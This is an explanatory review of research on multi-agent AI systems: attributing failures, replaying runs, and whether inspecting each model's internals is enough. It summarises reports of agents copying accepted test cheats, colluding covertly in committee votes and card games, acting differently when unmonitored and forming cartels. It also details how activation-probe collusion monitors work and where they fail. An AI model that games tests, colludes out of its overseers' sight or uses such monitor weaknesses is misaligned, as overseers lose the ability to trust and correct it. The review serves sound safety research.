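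According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators also need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. They need these to separate an incident's possible causes, which can lie in the system, such as its training or harness, in the situation, such as a malicious web page, and in the agent's own handling of the task.

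Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agentic systems, including the complete input to every step, and asked an AI investigator to find the step that caused each failure. It was right in 30% of cases with the full record and 19% without the inputs. Letting it rerun the system raised its accuracy to 33%.

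To replay a run, an investigator restores the system to an earlier step, changes one message and lets everything continue from there. The effect of the change is the difference in success rate between reruns with and without it. If 8 of 10 reruns succeed with the change and 3 of 10 without it, the change raised the success rate by 50 percentage points. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, a single success after the change could be luck. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a version for teams of agents, which keeps the earlier conversation fixed and samples alternative messages from one agent.

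*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to test explanations of failures. A language model proposed where a run had gone wrong, and the software then edited an instruction or plan at that point and continued the run. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of assistant tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on maths problems with a different agent system. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the explanations and left the rest unresolved. *CausalFlow* (2026) also reruns the steps after an edit, and looks for the smallest repair that works.

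Replay requires restoring the environment to an earlier state. Investigators of real incidents often have only the logs, because they can't unsend an email or reset a market.

### Blaming an agent or a step

Tracing a failure to its source from logs is hard. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When. In one of its runs, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings. Four steps later, an assistant left out one film when it compared two lists, but the wrong number appeared only at the end, when the team answered five instead of six.

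*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds such errors by first mapping which steps used the results of earlier steps. A language model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. On Who&When, this method identified the exact step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model simply read the whole log.

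| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Planted | 85.4% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, with reruns | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | Natural | Not measured | 32.3% | Rahman and colleagues |
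| TRAVERSE, software | Natural | Not measured | 26.8% | Rahman and colleagues |

The rows are not directly comparable. The TRAVERSE figures show how well the best of six leading models found an agent's first mistake. In the other benchmarks, the task is to find the error that decided the outcome, and Chen and colleagues sometimes blame a later checker that should have caught the mistake.

The high scores on Who&When Pro should also be treated with caution, because planted errors can leave clues. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators planted one error in each successful run and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) applied a simple word-based classifier to the reasoning at each step separately, and it still found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one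 system, the written reasoning stopped after the error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time.

Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, compared with at most 9 points for models without such training. Deng and colleagues did not train on the labels, so this clue probably doesn't explain their result, but natural failures may still be harder to locate than planted ones.

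The human labels are uncertain too. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the official answer doubtful in 14. GPT-5 matched the official answer in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. Some runs contained several separate attempts, each with its own error. In one attempt, the lead agent told a web agent to click a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem.

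*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three obstacles to finding the cause of a harm. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise, or there may be no decisive step because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions. Better records help with the first two obstacles but not the third, where there is no single cause to find.

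Suppose one agent writes dates as day/month and another reads them as month/day. Changing either agent's choice repairs the run, so replay makes each look fully responsible for the failure. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes a method that uses Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. Each choice then gets half the blame, which is fair, but an engineer would learn more from knowing that the agents had never agreed on a date format.

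Imperfect attribution can still be useful. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find first mistakes, and it outperformed the six leading models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### How organisations can use these methods

The Gradient Institute's two reports combine several of these methods into a procedure. The 2025 report, for organisations that control all their agents, recommends starting with simple simulations, then testing in a realistic but isolated environment, running a limited pilot, and finally deploying with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before it continues. The report also warns that close human supervision during a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

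The 2026 report, which the Australian government commissioned, extends this to agents from different organisations. Reid and colleagues advise testing the assembled system in the configuration people will use. Testers should corrupt a message, delay a reply or remove an agent, and see whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. Because a person's approval may not be an independent check, they should also slip known errors into the approval queue and count how many the human reviewers catch under a normal workload.

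How much an organisation can do depends on who controls the agents. If it controls all of them, it can log, stop and rerun every one. If several organisations share a platform, each depends on agreements to exchange monitoring data. On the open internet, an organisation can restrict its own agent's actions or deal only with agents that follow a voluntary standard, but it cannot inspect the context of a stranger's agent.

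*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the report, illustrates the first case with what appears to be the AI Village's search for a non-existent contact list. It suggests messages in a fixed format, a mixture of models and a way to return to an earlier saved state. All three are reasonable, but the summary reports no test of whether they would have stopped the search. Messages in a fixed format, for example, could still have carried the false claim.

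There is also little operating experience to draw on. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, had not yet seen one deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. But they note that agents working for different people in a company may interact through shared documents, calendars or code, and that the company might not think to log these interactions.

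## Is inspecting each model's internals enough?

A researcher with full access to a model can record every number it computes. Whether such records are enough to understand an agentic system depends on what the researcher wants from them. Four questions are easy to confuse:

1. Do the models' internals and inputs together fix what the system does?
2. Do they explain it?
3. Do they make it possible to predict it?
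4. Are the internals the practical place to change it?

The factors that determine each agent's behaviour can differ from those that are useful for explaining, predicting or changing the behaviour of the group. For example, each driver's brain and field of view may determine when that driver brakes, but an engineer would explain a traffic jam by a closed lane, predict it from the number of cars, and end it by reopening the lane.

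For agentic systems, only the question of what determines behaviour has a clear answer. Apart from chance and the environment's responses, the models' internals and inputs together determine how the system behaves, but the weights alone do not.

### Weights alone do not settle the outcome

Suppose four agents run on the same weights, and one starts with a new habit, such as using a particular file format. Each of the others adopts the habit once at least half of its neighbours, the agents whose work it can see, have it. No agent drops the habit after adopting it or starting with it.

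Each agent adopts the habit when at least half of its neighbours have it. If four agents are arranged in a line, A–B–C–D, and A starts the habit, it spreads to all of them. B adopts it because A is one of its two neighbours, C then adopts it because B is one of its two, and D follows because its only neighbour is C. If every agent can see every other, the habit doesn't spread, because A is only one of the three neighbours that B, C and D each have.

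| Who sees whom | Agent that starts | Agents with the habit at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A line | One at the end | 4 |
| Everyone sees everyone | Any | 1 |
| A hub and three others that see only the hub | The hub | 4 |
| A hub and three others that see only the hub | One of the others | 1 |

Someone who could read the weights perfectly would find the same rule in every row. The result also depends on who sees whom and which agent starts, and no model contains those facts. Anyone who knows them and the rule can work out the group's result by hand. Experiments on larger networks found the same dependence. Copies of one model agreed on a word in some networks but not in others.

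Activations reveal more than weights because they change with the context. C's activations would change once B's work entered C's context, but before B acted, they could not reveal that B would act.

A complete list of inputs would fill this gap. Someone with the weights, every context each agent receives and the random draws could reproduce every output. This result is limited because the agents wrote much of that context for one another, so the list already contains most of the system's history.

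### The case for studying the system

Miehling and colleagues argue that we have to understand each part of a system both on its own and by what it contributes to the whole. Each agent has its own cycle of acting, sensing and adapting, which sits inside larger loops at the three interfaces. The system could therefore have an ability, such as noticing mistakes, that nobody built into a model.

Miehling and colleagues qualify this claim. They do not expect a systems theory to bring immediate solutions, do not call for more agentic systems, and do not think new abilities appear automatically. Their examples of worrying behaviour are less persuasive than their argument. In one, a model behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it. In another, an agent in a simulated office could not find a colleague in the system, so it renamed another user with that colleague's name. Researchers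 found both behaviours by testing a single model or agent, which is the approach Miehling and colleagues consider too narrow.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed case, dividing the failures of groups into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). Any of these can happen even when each model is aligned, meaning that it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. For example, two agents that negotiate loyally for their clients can still miss a deal that both clients would have preferred, even though neither agent has a fault that an inspection could find.

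Hammond and colleagues also argue that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the text still answered ten factual questions. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which might look acceptable in a test of one. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of accumulation from true emergence. The example also shows that predicting harm sometimes requires little knowledge of the whole system, since anyone who had measured one rewrite and knew there would be eight could have estimated the damage.

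Other cases are harder to catch by inspecting one model at a time. Models that pass their safety tests separately can cause harm together if each carries out one innocuous step of a harmful task. A group may also behave as if it had a goal that no member has. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a termite colony. We can predict what the colony does by assuming it aims to build a mound, though it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has that aim. They doubt that methods for finding a goal inside one model will carry over easily to goals that only the group appears to have.

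They call this part of their argument speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no cases of risky collective agency among advanced AI agents. The group that formed on the message board in July 2026 may be an example.

Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* makes the general point that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This is logically correct, and the four-agent example would prove it if the habit were dangerous. But it does not establish how often safe agents form an unsafe collection.

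### The case for studying single models

Replacing one model with another in the same setting often changes behaviour a great deal, which suggests that interaction does not matter much more than the models do. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, while gpt-5.6-luna nearly always copied the cheat. GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in a shared store in every run under the main prompt, but Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never did.

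These differences are not fixed traits, since Claude and OpenAI models ranked the other way round in another experiment on copied cheating. A model contributes a way of responding to situations, which researchers can measure one model at a time.

Developers also train one model at a time, and a change to its weights reaches every agent that uses it. Hammond and colleagues point out that a few similar models may power most agents, which could then all fail in the same way. They class this as a network risk, but it is also a reason to inspect those models closely, because fixing a flaw in one can repair many systems at once. For instance, when Anthropic left certain training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the model stopped forming cartels in a simulated market.

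Internals can also reveal how a model interprets what other agents do, such as whether it takes cheating that was accepted as permission to cheat. Vaid's agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning, for example that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". But written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, so a separate source of evidence is useful. Vaid's probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B registered accepted cheating as partial permission.

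A probe reading shows that the activations carry information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change the activations along the direction the probe detects and see whether the agent cheats more or less. Vaid could also interpret the reading only through a team-level experiment, which compared agents that had seen different versions of the shared record.

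### Pooling evidence from several agents

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). They measure each agent's activations, then use all the measurements together to decide whether some of the agents are colluding.

They began with 50 committee discussions in 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. Four copies of a model voted between two options. In half the runs, two of them had instructions to steer the vote towards a worse option and hide that they were working together. Rose and colleagues trained a probe to tell the colluders' activations from those of honest agents. The probe amounts to a direction $d$ in the space of activations, and agent $j$, with activations $z_j$, receives the score

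$$s_j = z_j \cdot d$$

A higher score means that the agent's activations look more like a colluder's. There are several ways to turn four scores into a verdict on the group. One is to take the highest. Another is to average the top two and subtract the average of the other two:

$$S = \frac{s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}}{2}$$

Here $s_{[1]}$ is the highest score and $s_{[4]}$ the lowest. Some made-up scores show why the choice matters:

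| Group | Scores | Highest | Top two minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Two colluders and two honest agents | 1.3, 1.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Four honest agents on a topic that raises every score | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The difference in scores within the group can distinguish the colluders from honest agents on a sensitive topic, which the highest score cannot do. The other three methods use several summary statistics of the scores, the agents' full activations sorted by score, and the average similarity between agents' activations.

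Rose and colleagues report results as the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The table shows the best of the five methods in each case.

| Model | Committees in a new field | New kinds of task | Card game with covert signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
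| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The new tasks included reviewing code and framing news stories. GPT-OSS produced usable examples of collusion on only three of the six kinds of task. The card game gives the strongest support for looking inside models, because language models that read only the transcripts could not identify the colluders without examples of the kind of signals colluders use.

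These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the best way of pooling varied from case to case and a monitor would have to choose one in advance. For GPT-OSS in the card game, the five pooling methods scored between 0.40 and 0.99.

A method with a score near 1 can also have a practical weakness. On the new tasks with Llama, the best method caught 38% of collusion at a threshold that raised false alarms in 1% of honest runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved collusion, this method would catch 38 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 28% of its alarms would be right.

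### From instructed to unprompted collusion

All these agents had instructions to collude, so a probe trained on them might partly detect the instructions rather than the collusion. Rose and colleagues varied the wording and the scenarios to reduce this risk. For the same reason, they also tried the probes in a setting designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents review each other's work for ten rounds. A bug prevents the agents from sending each other enough text to check the work properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway, without being told to.

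| Pooling method | Score on unprompted collusion |
|---|---|
| Full activations, sorted by probe score | 0.73 |
| Similarity between agents' activations | 0.64 |
| Top scores minus the rest | 0.51 |
| Several summary statistics of the scores | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.49 |

The three methods that performed at chance use only the probe scores, while the two that did better use the full activations. The direction learned from instructed colluders was apparently no use here by itself, but the activations contained some other signal.

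It is also uncertain whether the agents were colluding. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but the agents mentioned coordinating in only two of them. Rose and colleagues say the rest may include poor judgement as well as deliberate collusion. If so, the low scores partly reflect doubtful labels.

Larger groups pose another difficulty. When Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight Qwen3 agents, two of them colluding, the best score on the new kinds of task fell from 0.88 to 0.64, though the card game remained easy. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July 2026, and nobody knew in advance how many would join the intrusion.

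Probably no pooling method is best for every group. Suppose a monitor scores 100 agents, and honest agents' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one agent scores 5, the highest score reveals it, but the average rises by only 0.05, which is half the average's standard deviation of 0.1. If every agent's score instead rises by 0.5, the average is five standard deviations above normal, while the highest score rises only from about 2.5 to 3.0, which could easily be chance. Choosing a method therefore requires some idea of how many agents collude and how strongly, which can't be learned from one agent's activations.

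The definition of collusion raises a similar problem. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would call harmful actions collusion only if the agents would not have taken them without communicating. Testing this means rerunning the system without the messages, which is often impossible. They therefore use a weaker definition, which requires only that the agents communicated and then acted harmfully.

The method also needs every agent's activations. A company that runs its own agents on open models can record them, and so can the provider of a closed model for its own agents. But when agents from several companies interact, normally no single company can see all the activations. Agents may also change their behaviour if they know about the monitor. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which the probes still ranked such runs well but sometimes caught far fewer of them at a fixed threshold.

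### The same problem inside one model

Inspecting a single model's internals also raises a problem of parts and wholes. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to the components of single models. These components were mostly attention heads, which gather information from earlier in the text. In one model they were instead experts, sub-networks of which the model activates only a few for each token.

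Researchers recorded the overall size of each attention head's output for every token as a model wrote a 100-token answer. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how much lasting information was redundant and how much was synergistic. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those near the input and output were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

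They also tested whether these heads affect performance. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to randomly chosen heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. In a small maths model, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to retrain half of the heads at a time. Retraining the most synergistic half worked better than retraining a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations over five runs) or the most redundant half (by about 5.0). They found no such difference when they trained the model on worked examples instead.

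Synergy may not be why these heads matter. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which could be important for other reasons, so a fairer test would compare heads with high and low synergy in the same layer. The measurement also uses only the size of a head's output, which discards most of what the head computes, because two very different outputs can have the same size. It also leaves out the model's other main components, its multilayer perceptrons, which researchers think store factual knowledge.

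Even so, the experiments suggest that describing what each attention head does separately would not fully explain a model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say that studies of individual circuits often struggle to explain how the parts work together. Studying a model's internals instead of the wider system therefore still requires studying how parts interact. Riedl and Rosas point out that a "part" of a language model could be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer.

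A single model is much easier to study than a group of agents. Researchers can record all of its parts, disable any of them and run the same input again. Riedl and Rosas distinguish steps in the evidence for synergy: detecting it, locating it, identifying its causes, controlling it and using it to predict. Researchers have located synergistic attention heads inside models and then damaged or retrained them. In groups of agents, they have mostly detected synergy and varied prompts to see how it changes.

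Riedl and Rosas also propose a link between the levels. Reasoning about others' thoughts seemed to matter in both the guessing game and human-AI pairs, and they predict that messages from people who do it well will activate a model's synergistic heads more strongly. If so, researchers could trace a difference between human-AI pairs to particular components, but the prediction is still a conjecture.

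### Explaining, predicting and intervening

Explaining an event usually means explaining why it happened instead of something else, so the right level of explanation depends on the comparison. Four agents adopted the habit in the line, but only one did when every agent could see all the others. The models were identical, so the connections explain the difference. The models themselves explain why gpt-5.6-luna agents copied a cheat while Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test in the same situation. In a real incident, both the models and the situation usually differ from any available comparison, so investigators need evidence about each.

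Evidence about agents' internals and evidence about group behaviour rarely come from the same system. Vaid used his probe on Llama 3.1 8B but built his networks from gpt-5.6-luna agents, so he could not trace a cue from one agent's activations to the spread of cheating through a network. Researchers do not yet know whether internals can explain a group's behaviour in that much detail.

It is also unclear whether emergent behaviour can be predicted, except in simple cases. The successful forecasts of naming games and shared posts used measurements on single models, which supports studying models one at a time. But those measurements were of the models' outputs, not their activations, and the forecasts also required information about how the agents interacted. Inspecting internals would be most useful for agents that could face too many contexts to test, if similar activations reliably led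 to similar actions in new situations. The weak transfer from instructed to unprompted collusion is a reason for caution about assuming that they do.

Researchers have changed groups' behaviour by intervening at both levels, and the levels interact. Vaid added a note to the shared record saying that the test was faulty. This roughly halved the share of agents that copied the cheat for gpt-4.1 (86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but for gpt-5.6-luna the share fell only from 95% to 81%. Telling gpt-4.1 agents that the record only described what teammates had done had little effect, and 80% still copied the cheat. A change to the shared record therefore has to be tested with the models that will read it.

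Where it is practical to intervene also depends on who is acting. A company that rents a closed model can edit prompts, records and permissions, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer may not know which agents it will meet. Some safeguards don't require access to internals. Hammond and colleagues give the example of circuit breakers in financial markets, which automatically halt trading after an extreme price movement, whatever caused it.

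Inspection can itself become an interaction between agents. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues noted that some automated methods for interpreting a model rely on other models, as do many schemes for supervising AI. These schemes generally assume that the supervising and supervised models have different objectives, and they would fail if the two colluded. At the time, few researchers had tested how well such schemes withstand collusion. Investigators of the July 2026 incident encountered a milder form of the problem, because the model that did much of their analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.
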